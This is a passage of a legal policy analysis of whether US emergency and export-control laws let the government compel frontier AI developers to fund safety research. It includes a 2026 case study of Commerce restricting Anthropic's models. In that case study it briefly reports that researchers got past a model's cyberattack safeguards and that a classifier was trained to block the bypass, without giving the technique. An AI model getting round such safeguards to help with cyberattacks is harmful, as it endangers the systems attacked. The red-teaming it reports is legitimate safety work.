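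A company must accept a set-aside, but the set-aside does not itself buy any research, and the company could still have grounds to reject the rated orders that follow. A cloud company would have few such grounds, since its business is renting out computing power. A developer that sells access to a model but uses its chips only for its own work could object that it does not supply computing time. Commerce could override this objection, but directing the set-aside at companies that already rent out chips would be simpler.

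A company could also object if it had to give up part of its cluster while its rivals kept all of theirs, because Commerce may not make any supplier give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market".

Ten thousand chips running all year provide 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 8,760). At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the government would owe about $219 million. Prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract. At $1.50 the total would be about $131 million, and at $4 about $350 million.

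Even the middle figure, which excludes researchers' salaries, exceeds the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic. A priority rating moves an agency's order ahead of others but provides no money, so the agency would need funds that Congress had appropriated for the purpose.

The allocation rules do not provide for payment when reserved chips sit idle. If the government placed no orders for a month, the company would have held back 7.3 million chip-hours, worth $18.25 million at the same price. The company would have good reason to ask a court for compensation. An agency should therefore reserve capacity only when it has the projects and the budget to use it.

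### A floor with no buyer

A safety research floor would remove that expense from the federal budget. Suppose Commerce orders every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to devote at least 10% of its computing power to safety research for a year. Each developer chooses its own projects and pays for them. A developer with 100,000 chips would still give up 87.6 million chip-hours, but Congress would not have to appropriate anything. The floor appeals politically mainly because it needs no appropriation, which is also why it fits the Act so poorly.

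The connection to national defense is loose because the developer picks the research. A developer might study how to stop a chatbot from flattering its users, which is useful but has no obvious bearing on defense. Commerce could limit the floor to research on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. That would strengthen the connection, but the more closely officials specified the work, the more the order would look like government research that the government had refused to pay for.

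The priority power cannot support a floor, because it only ranks "contracts or orders" against each other, and a developer deciding how many chips its safety team gets is not performing anyone's contract. The statute refers to "acceptance and performance" of contracts or orders, which describes a purchase order that a supplier receives from a buyer. This weighs against an argument the government could make, that the floor is itself an "order". Commerce's regulation treats rated orders the same way, with a delivery date and the supplier's regular terms of sale. Under a floor, the developer has no customer and delivers nothing, so there is no other customer's order for the research to take priority over.

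### The argument from "upon such conditions"

The allocation power gives the government a better argument, because it does not require a buyer and lets the president set conditions. On a broad reading, a data center is a facility whose capacity can serve several purposes, and the president would be allocating that capacity if he assigned a tenth of it to safety research.

Commerce's rules offer some support for an order requiring safety research. A directive may "divert the use of materials, services, or facilities from one purpose to another", and an allocation plan must contain a percentage of capacity for a stated purpose. Commerce can bind a whole class of companies by publishing the order in the Federal Register. Requiring the same percentage from every developer would also be easy to defend as equitable. The government could also cite Congress's finding, in section 2 of the Act, that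 preparedness requires "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use".

A drafter could strengthen the argument by making the floor a condition of an allocation in the ordinary sense. Commerce might take control of the supply of AI chips and release them only to developers that accept the floor. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar scheme, in which chips would go to developers that meet licensing requirements. But chips are materials, so the president would first have to make the two findings that section 101(b) requires. The government would also be taking over a large market to obtain research that it could buy much more easily.

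The president may attach conditions when he allocates something, and the regulation defines allocation, in a copy of the eCFR text, as "control of the distribution of materials, services or facilities". The developer could argue that a company running its own research on its own chips distributes nothing. The government could answer that the company distributes capacity among its own projects, and the rule on diverting facilities to another purpose partly supports that answer. A court that looked only at this wording could side with either party.

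The rest of the regulation favors the developer. Commerce may use allocations only when rated orders are inadequate, and the Code of Federal Regulations describes them as a way "to address a supply problem". The government could argue that safety research is in short supply, but if it had never placed a rated order for any, it could hardly show that rated orders were inadequate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued these allocation rules in 2014 because a 2009 law required them. After public comment, Commerce could revise them to cover a company's internal research, but it would still have to persuade a court that the statute allows this.

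The parts of the Act that mention research and development also weigh against reading it to allow a required minimum of safety research. Congress's statement of policy calls for "every effort" to "foster cooperation" on research between the defense and commercial sectors. Section 107 lets the president offer "appropriate incentives" to develop domestic sources of critical technology items. Since Congress wrote about cooperation and incentives in these provisions, it is odd to read the word "conditions" elsewhere in the Act as a power to make companies do research at their own expense.

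The broad reading also has no obvious limit. If the president can set the share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety, he could also tell a drug company to spend a fifth of its laboratory budget on antibiotics, or a bank to assign a tenth of its programmers to cybersecurity. Both orders would serve national defense as the Act defines it. A judge would want clearer statutory language before accepting that Congress had given the president control over private research budgets. Baker advises officials to ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean, and a drafter considering a minimum share for safety should ask before writing the order.

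A court would probably reject the floor, but a short emergency directive would have a better chance. Suppose attackers were exploiting a flaw in a widely used model to break into hospitals, and Commerce ordered the developer to spend a stated amount of computing power on finding and fixing it for 30 days. That order would have a specific objective, an end date and a direct link to critical infrastructure. The government could also argue that it had no time to negotiate a rated contract. The developer could still argue that nobody was distributing anything, but a judge would worry less about how far the government might extend its authority.

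### Compliance without more safety research

An order that survived in court could still produce little new research, most obviously because developers could meet a minimum requirement by relabeling existing work as safety research. A developer required to devote 10,000 chips to safety might already use 7,000 to train its models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. It would need to add only 3,000 chips if all of that work counted, but 10,000 if none did. The definition of safety research could therefore matter more than the percentage required.

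The developer could also reduce the total from which officials calculate its share, for instance by moving computing work to an affiliate the order does not cover. A criminal case would be hard to win, because the Act punishes only willful violations and a company with a plausible way of counting could say it had tried to comply.

Commerce could instead require each developer to do more safety research than it did the year before. This would make it harder to relabel other work as safety research, provided officials counted the same activities in both years. But it would demand the most from developers that had already done a lot, and any developer that expected the rule would have a reason to cut its safety work beforehand.

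A different risk with contracts and set-asides is that the developer will take the capacity from its existing safety work. A company's own safety research is unrated, so rated work can displace it. Suppose a company uses 6,000 chips for that research when Commerce reserves 10,000 for government safety projects. The company could take all 6,000 from its safety team and 4,000 from elsewhere. Officials would count 10,000 chips, but the total used for safety research would rise by only 4,000. If the government's projects were less useful than the ones they replaced, the public might be worse off.

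The same thing can happen with people, who are harder to replace than chips. The specialists who could test a model for the Pentagon may be the ones who test it before its public release. Commerce could try to prevent this with a directive that forbids the company to take resources from its existing safety work, but officials would need to know what that work was to enforce the directive.

Researchers may also refuse, since the government can compel the company but not its staff. A company can use the rating to obtain services from an outside testing firm, but not to hire or keep an employee. If key people resign and the work is delayed, the company must tell the agency at once, explain the delay and give a new date. Baker recalls that Google employees balked at working on Project Maven, a Defense Department AI project, and researchers who care about safety might likewise object to doing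 safety research for the military. An agency can write hours, logs and deadlines into a contract, but a reluctant team could meet those terms without looking hard for problems.

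## Emergency and national-security laws outside the Act

If the Defense Production Act can't support a safety research floor, an administration could turn to other emergency and national-security laws. Most of these let the government forbid an activity or attach conditions to it, but none clearly lets it order a company to do research. Export control law would be the most useful, because a developer that wants foreign customers may accept conditions that the government could not impose directly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline, and by the time the controls ended, the company had promised new safety work.

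| Statute | Trigger | Who can be bound | What the government can order | Can it compel work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A presidential declaration | Nobody directly | Nothing, but the declaration unlocks other statutes | No |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Blocking, limits, licenses and records | Doubtful |
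| Export Control Reform Act | A national security or foreign policy reason, with no emergency needed | Anyone who exports a controlled item or releases it to a foreign person | A license, with conditions | Only as the price of a license |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclamation of war, a threat of war or, for radio, another emergency | Owners of communications facilities | Closure or government control | No, but the government could run the facility itself |
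| Invention Secrecy Act | A finding that disclosing an invention would harm national security | Patent applicants | Secrecy | No |

### What declaring an emergency does

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define the term. A declaration makes available only the powers that Congress has placed in more than a hundred other statutes. The president must specify which of those powers he is using, and the conditions in each statute still apply.

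A president could therefore declare dangerous AI a national emergency and still have no authority to give a developer an order. The president would need a listed statute that covers what the developer is being told to do. Many of the listed statutes concern military personnel, federal spending or public contracts, and do not apply to how a private laboratory runs its research.

An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, as presidents routinely do. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice Congress usually needs two-thirds of each house. Neither the Defense Production Act nor export control law requires an emergency declaration, so declaring an AI emergency would not expand the government's powers under either.

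### IEEPA needs a foreign connection

IEEPA is the statute behind most American economic sanctions. The president can use it only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and only to deal with that threat. He can then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He can also require people to keep records of those transactions and hand over information about them.

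The 2023 executive order used IEEPA only for cloud providers with foreign customers, as Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements On AI Technologies* (2023) explains. An American cloud provider would have had to report when a foreign person used its service to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities. President Biden didn't need to declare a new emergency, because President Obama had declared one in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

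IEEPA would be much harder to use against an American company that trains its own model on its own chips in Texas. The government could argue that the company's foreign investors have an "interest" in its property, a term the Treasury Department reads very broadly when it enforces sanctions. But under ordinary corporate law, owning shares in a company gives an investor no property in its chips. The threat must also come largely from abroad. Foreign hackers misusing an American model would fit that requirement better than a model that escapes its developer's control.

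IEEPA's list of powers includes the power to "direct and compel" dealings in property with a foreign interest. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), for example, the Supreme Court upheld an order that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets. A drafter might read "direct and compel" as authority to order safety research, but running a research program is very different from transferring assets. In 2026, the Court also declined to find a power to impose tariffs in the same list.

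IEEPA also bars the president from regulating or prohibiting the import or export of "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020, two federal district courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its answers are arguably informational materials too. The government could reply that working code for breaking into a hospital's network is closer to a tool than to a newspaper. That reply is persuasive for dangerous code but much weaker as a defense of a ban on everything a model might write for a foreign user.

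### Communications facilities and secret patents

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over radio and wire communications. The president can close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The power over wire communications, which Congress added in January 1942, requires the president to proclaim a war or a threat of war. If the government takes control of a facility, it must pay the owner just compensation.

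The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government take over a facility, so the power to do so under the Communications Act would matter if it covered data centers. The best argument that it does is that that statute defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, and a data center receives prompts and sends back answers over cables.

However, that argument works better for the equipment that carries messages than for the chips that train a model, because training and safety research don't transmit anything to anyone. A court might let the government cut a data center's outside connections in wartime, but it would probably not accept that a laboratory becomes a communications facility just because it has an internet connection. Section 706 also does not let the government order the laboratory's staff to do research.

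The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is even less useful. If a defense agency concludes that disclosing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the applicant to keep it secret. The applicant can then seek compensation. The Act does not let the government require further research, and a developer can avoid most secrecy orders by not applying for a patent. If the invention were a way to make models safer, an order would stop other developers from learning about it.

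### Export controls on model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports for national security or foreign policy reasons without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items. The regulations can require a license to send a controlled item abroad.

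Export controls can also require a license inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Foreign persons are broadly people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies not incorporated in the United States. A laboratory might therefore need a license to show controlled technology to a foreign engineer on its own staff.

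The bureau can impose such a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public comment. A willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the Defense Production Act.

A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI system to fit into this law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the actual technology item. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful models unless the developer had published them. The rule used the same threshold as the 2023 reporting order, 10^26 training operations.

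The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. A drafter who wants to control weights would need to check whether the bureau has formally removed the rule from the regulations.

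A control on weights would affect few customers even if it were reinstated. Customers usually access a closed model over the internet, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. The control would mainly affect foreign data centers that hold copies and foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the control could bar some of the researchers a developer needs to fix a dangerous model.

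### The letter that took Fable offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went to selected users. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it gave any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

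Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the government's order, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order concerned only foreign persons, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. In the exemption letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them to use it. He withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

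The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

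Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic later reproduced the results with less capable models, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If other models could produce the same results, Commerce would have trouble explaining why it restricted only Anthropic's. Commerce's case for restricting all foreign users rested on the claim that Fable's safeguards were inadequate, so the factual dispute also affected the legal argument.

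### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter, according to Mayer Brown. One was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was a regulation on the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that ground to cover every foreign person. The letter applied to Canadians, although Canada is not one of the listed countries. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export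 Administration Regulations* (2026)).

The harder legal question is whether a developer exports anything when a foreign user prompts its model and gets an answer. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access. A company would argue that Congress would not need this bill if Commerce could already regulate remote access.

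Commerce could answer that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but giving the compiled program to a foreign person in the United States is still not a deemed export.

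Commerce has a better argument for controlling particular answers. If a model explains how to build a controlled cyber weapon, that explanation may itself be "technology", and the developer plainly releases it to the user. This might justify requiring a license for such answers, but it does not easily justify cutting off a user who wants help with a spreadsheet. The June letter, however, named the models rather than any category of answers.

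Under the current text, Commerce's authority is therefore strong over weights, plausible over specific dangerous answers and doubtful over all use by foreigners. No court has ruled on whether Commerce can control all use by foreigners. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian engineers, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

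### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for restoring the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

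By then, Anthropic had also trained a classifier, a separate system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. According to Spencer Fane, the classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases, and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently tested the improved safeguards.

The company went further in its announcement than Lutnick's letter did. It promised the government early access to new models, dedicated teams for joint research on "shared government priorities", and "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). This is probably the closest the government has come to obtaining safety research through export controls.

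However, Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide, and Lutnick did not list the pledge among the commitments he relied on. If the company provided very little, officials would struggle to prove that it had broken a promise, although they could still claim that circumstances had changed. It is also unclear how much of this work Anthropic would have done anyway, since it had already tested Fable with the government before release.

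The controls may have influenced other developers too. On the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request, and officials did not need to send it a letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not one "that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

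### Export controls as a threat

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology. By then Michael was also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relationship with the laboratories.

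Michael said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model the government had found to be jailbroken. He cited this as evidence that the administration would act quickly in an emergency. The episode will also make other developers take informal government requests more seriously.

But Michael's comments could hurt the government in court. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes controls for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and a company's general reluctance to cooperate is neither. A California judge had already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A developer that received a letter after a policy dispute would quote Michael to argue that Commerce was punishing it. Commerce would have a stronger case if it had made a written technical finding before the dispute and applied the same test to rival models.

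### A license conditioned on a safety research floor

Suppose a developer with 100,000 AI chips plans to offer a new model worldwide. The Commerce Department sends it a letter requiring a license to send the weights abroad or give foreign persons access. The department then offers a two-year license on the condition that the developer devote 10% of its computing power to safety research. The condition would cost the developer about $219 million a year, the same as a direct 10% floor.

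Commerce would have a better case for this condition than for a floor imposed under the Defense Production Act. Because it can refuse a license, it would argue that it can also grant one with conditions. Export licenses routinely carry conditions about who may use an item, how the exporter must secure it and what the exporter must report. Breaking a condition violates the regulations. If the research concerned how foreign attackers might misuse the model, Commerce could argue that the research reduced the risk that justified the control.

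The AI Diffusion Rule provides some precedent for using percentages. Under the rule, a large American cloud company could get a general authorization to send advanced chips to data centers in many countries if it kept at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States. This condition limited where the company could put its chips but not what it could use them for. The administration abandoned the rule, so no court tested it.

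The developer's best argument would be that it does not need the license. If remote access is not an export, Commerce cannot require a license for it and therefore cannot attach the condition. Commerce could still require a license to export the weights, but the developer could avoid needing one by keeping the weights on American servers and limiting which employees can reach them.

The developer could also argue that the condition has too little to do with the export. The floor would apply to all of its computing power, including chips used for models that foreigners will never access. Even if Commerce limited the research to foreign misuse, a percentage of total computing power would be an odd measure of the risk from one exported model.

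The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees for processing or considering license applications. The developer could argue that the floor is in effect a $219 million fee. Critics cited the same prohibition in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. A research condition is easier to defend because the government receives no money and ordinary security conditions also cost exporters money. But the developer's objection becomes stronger the more the condition looks like a price for access to foreign markets.

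Even if the condition is lawful, the developer can avoid it by not exporting. Its choice will depend on how much it earns from foreign users. If it keeps 10% of foreign revenue after costs, it needs about $2.19 billion a year in foreign revenue to cover the $219 million cost of the condition. A developer with $4 billion in foreign revenue would earn $400 million and probably accept the condition. One with $1 billion would earn $100 million and be better off leaving the foreign market, if leaving cost nothing.

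Stopping exports could still be expensive, because the June letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States. A developer would have to check the nationality of its users there and keep some of its own staff away from the model. Anthropic could not do this in 90 minutes, but a developer with several months' notice might. It could also keep selling older models that the letter did not name.

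Commerce has strong legal support for a license requirement that covers only weights, but most developers could avoid it without losing many customers. Extending the requirement to all foreign use would make it much harder to avoid, though Commerce may not have the authority to do that.

The regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, so a developer could also try to escape them by publishing the model's weights. Commerce might dispute whether a developer can do this after receiving a letter, and few companies would want to give away their most valuable product. But publishing a dangerous model would increase the risk that a safety rule is meant to reduce.

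The condition would also miss some of the risks that safety research is meant to reduce. A developer could keep a powerful model inside the United States, limit access to American employees, and use it to design the next one. The developer would not need an export license, so it would not have to do safety research, even if the model were hard to control.

A drafter should therefore tie the condition to the export. Commerce could require the developer to test the model's safeguards before offering each new version abroad, to fix serious failures and to report misuse by foreign users. These duties resemble the commitments in Lutnick's June 30 letter and would be easier to check than a share of all computing power. They would produce less research than a 10% floor, but the developer would find it harder to argue that they were unrelated to the export.

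## Limits the courts would apply

A developer challenging a rated order, a license condition or a safety research floor in court would raise many of the same arguments against each, even though the three measures rest on different statutes. It would first argue that Congress never gave the president the power to impose the measure. If that failed, it could invoke constitutional protections for speech, property and fair procedure. Judges usually decide the question of power first, because an order that no statute authorizes is invalid regardless of the constitutional claims.

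### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

*Youngstown*, the 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, is still the leading case on presidential power over private companies. Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer had carried out the seizure by telling the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court, available on FindLaw, held that the president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

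Justice Robert Jackson agreed, and later courts have relied on his concurrence more than on Black's opinion. He described three situations:

- When Congress has authorized the president's action, expressly or by implication, his power is at its greatest and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
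- When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its weakest, and he has only those constitutional powers that Congress cannot override.

Jackson thought the president's authority for the steel seizure was at its weakest because Congress had already provided other ways to obtain plants and supplies, including the Defense Production Act's requisition procedure. Black also pointed out that Congress had rejected a 1947 amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies.

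A reporting order is legally strongest if section 705 authorizes its questions. If a question serves no purpose that section 705 allows, the government could not easily argue that Congress was silent, because Congress attached conditions to the power it granted there. For example, a survey that duplicated adequate data held by another agency would conflict with those conditions. A court could therefore uphold some questions in a survey and reject others as contrary to the statute.

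The president's authority to require a minimum level of safety research would also be strongest if the words "upon such conditions" in section 101 covered it. If they did not, the government would argue that Congress had never addressed AI research, which would put the order in the "zone of twilight." The developer would answer that Congress had let the requisition power lapse, later repealed it, and chosen cooperation and incentives as its research policy. The developer has the better argument, although letting a power lapse is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than voting one down. If Congress considered a safety research mandate and rejected it, an order imposing the same mandate would be much more like Truman's order seizing the steel mills.

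The president's military role would not give the floor a legal basis. Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to command forces against the outside world, but not to use that power in a lawful economic dispute at home. An order about how an American laboratory divides its computing power is a domestic economic measure, even if it addresses the danger of a foreign attack.

### The 2026 tariff decision

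When the government does cite a statute, the major questions doctrine can make its reliance on that statute harder to defend. Under this doctrine, courts want clear authorization from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used it to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers, and a plan to shift the country's power generation away from coal. In each case, the government had relied on broad wording that, read literally, could have covered what it did.

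On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court held that these words do not include a power to tax. The government had by then collected more than $200 billion in tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

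Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts applied it in a part of his opinion that Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. She noted that IEEPA combines nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction to give the president 99 possible actions and that, apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

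The Regulatory Review describes the major questions doctrine as more tenuous after this split. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) considers the doctrine's future far from settled and thinks the decision could affect delegated powers well beyond trade. Lower courts must still follow the earlier cases in which a majority applied the doctrine, so a developer can keep citing it.

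### What the justices wrote about national security

The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, and Roberts refused, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The government therefore can't rely on such an exception to defend an AI order under IEEPA. The refusal matters less for the Defense Production Act, because most of that act does not depend on an emergency.

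The justices disagreed more about security and foreign affairs. Roberts accepted that Congress may want to give the president flexibility in these areas, but saw no reason to presume this for tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone. Gorsuch thought the doctrine might apply with less force where the president and Congress share authority, as they do over the military, which Congress raises and the president commands. Kavanaugh went furthest and wrote that the doctrine should play no role in "national security or foreign policy contexts".

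Under Gorsuch's approach, the doctrine would apply in full to a minimum safety standard for every large AI developer, because such a standard regulates domestic commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. It would not apply in full to a rated order to test a model that the armed forces use, because that order is close to the president's command of the military.

Kavanaugh's exception might cover any order under the Defense Production Act, since all the Act's main powers depend on national defense. But when he explained why the tariffs were a foreign affairs matter, he stressed that they did not apply to goods made in America, whereas a safety floor would apply to American companies working at home. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito had also voted to block the workplace vaccine mandate.

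A government lawyer defending a broad order would seek votes from the six justices who did not join Roberts's discussion of the doctrine. Kagan and her two colleagues reject the requirement of special clarity, and the three dissenters would not apply it to national security. But the lawyer would need votes from both groups, which have seldom agreed on how broadly to read a president's powers.

### Does the doctrine apply to a law for directing the economy?

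The government's best reply is that the Act is openly a law for directing private industry. Rozenshtein calls it an "explicit economic-direction statute" in which Congress clearly authorized some kinds of compulsion. Section 101 expressly lets the president compel contracts and allocate resources, so no one could accuse him of finding those powers in an obscure clause.

Part of the tariff decision also helps the government. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Court had let the president impose fees on oil imports under a trade law that authorized him to take such action "as he deems necessary". Roberts distinguished that law from IEEPA, which he said lacked "such sweeping, discretion-conferring language". The allocation power in section 101 has similar wording, "as he shall deem necessary or appropriate". All six justices in the majority joined this part of the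 opinion.

A floor would also cost little compared with the sums at stake in these cases. A 10% floor would cost 15 developers with 100,000 chips each about $3.3 billion a year, based on the earlier estimate of $219 million per developer. The eviction ban that the Court blocked in 2021 involved nearly $50 billion, and the government had projected that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

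The developer would answer with another passage from Roberts, who wrote that a statute dealing with major problems does not necessarily delegate every major power for which there is a "colorable textual basis". On this view, Congress clearly chose to let the president put a tank factory's military orders first, but that does not show that it let him set research budgets.

*Algonquin* is also of limited help to the government. The trade law in that case gave the president discretion over a stated task, adjusting imports, and a neighboring provision expressly mentioned duties. Section 101 gives the president discretion over allocations. That discretion, however broad, does not help the government if a company running its own research on its own chips is not part of an allocation.

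Another of Roberts's reasons against the tariffs was that no president had imposed any under IEEPA in about 50 years. Likewise, no president has used the Defense Production Act to impose a research quota in its 76 years. The government could point out that the Act has supported research. According to Mehra, President Carter used it to fund research on synthetic fuels, and President Reagan used it for research and development on rare earth mining, fiber optics and microelectronics. But none of the past uses she describes made a company pay for its own research.

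The doctrine should therefore make little difference to an ordinary rated order or a survey of a few large companies. It is a serious obstacle to a floor, even at $3.3 billion, because the Court has treated compliance costs in the billions as significant and because the same reading of the Act would give presidents control over research in other industries.

Even judges who reject the doctrine could strike down a floor. Kagan reads the disputed words alongside the surrounding text and asks how Congress normally delegates. The other powers in section 101 let the President put one customer ahead of another, make a company accept a contract, or control where goods and services go. A duty to do research that no customer has ordered does not resemble any of them.

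### Less deference to the Commerce Department's reading

Before 2024, Commerce could have asked a court to accept any reasonable interpretation it gave to an unclear provision. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's experience, especially if the agency has long read the law the same way.

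The facts of *Loper Bright* resemble a dispute over a minimum AI safety requirement. Commerce's fisheries service had made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not clearly require this. The lower courts had deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court told them to interpret the statute themselves and did not rule on whether the fee was lawful.

*Loper Bright* preserves discretion that Congress has expressly granted. The Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility, and sections 101 and 705 both use it. When a statute grants such discretion, judges check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. So a court would decide for itself whether a floor is an allocation. If it is, the court would give the government more room to decide whether 10% is an appropriate amount.

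Courts give weight to consistent agency practice, which helps the government somewhat. Commerce has run industrial base surveys for many years, so its reading of section 705 as covering companies without defense contracts deserves some respect. A new reading of "allocate" that includes a company's internal research would have no such history and would depart from Commerce's own definition of the word.

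### Reports and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have this protection too, but they routinely file tax returns, accident reports and securities disclosures without a constitutional dispute. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that the government may require commercial advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this lenient test extends beyond advertising.

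Test results are easier to defend as facts than a company's opinion about the dangers of its own systems. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court reviewed a California law requiring online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on contested questions and pushed them to restrict lawful speech. California argued that the reports were confidential, but the court did not think this solved the problem.

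A developer would cite that case against an order to assess whether its model endangers society. Its objection would be weaker if officials asked how often the model completed a defined cyberattack in testing. A drafter should therefore ask for scores, methods and logs, and leave officials to draw their own conclusions. Section 705's confidentiality rules also help, because a company that reports privately to Commerce does not have to deliver the government's message to its customers.

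### Is training a model a form of speech?

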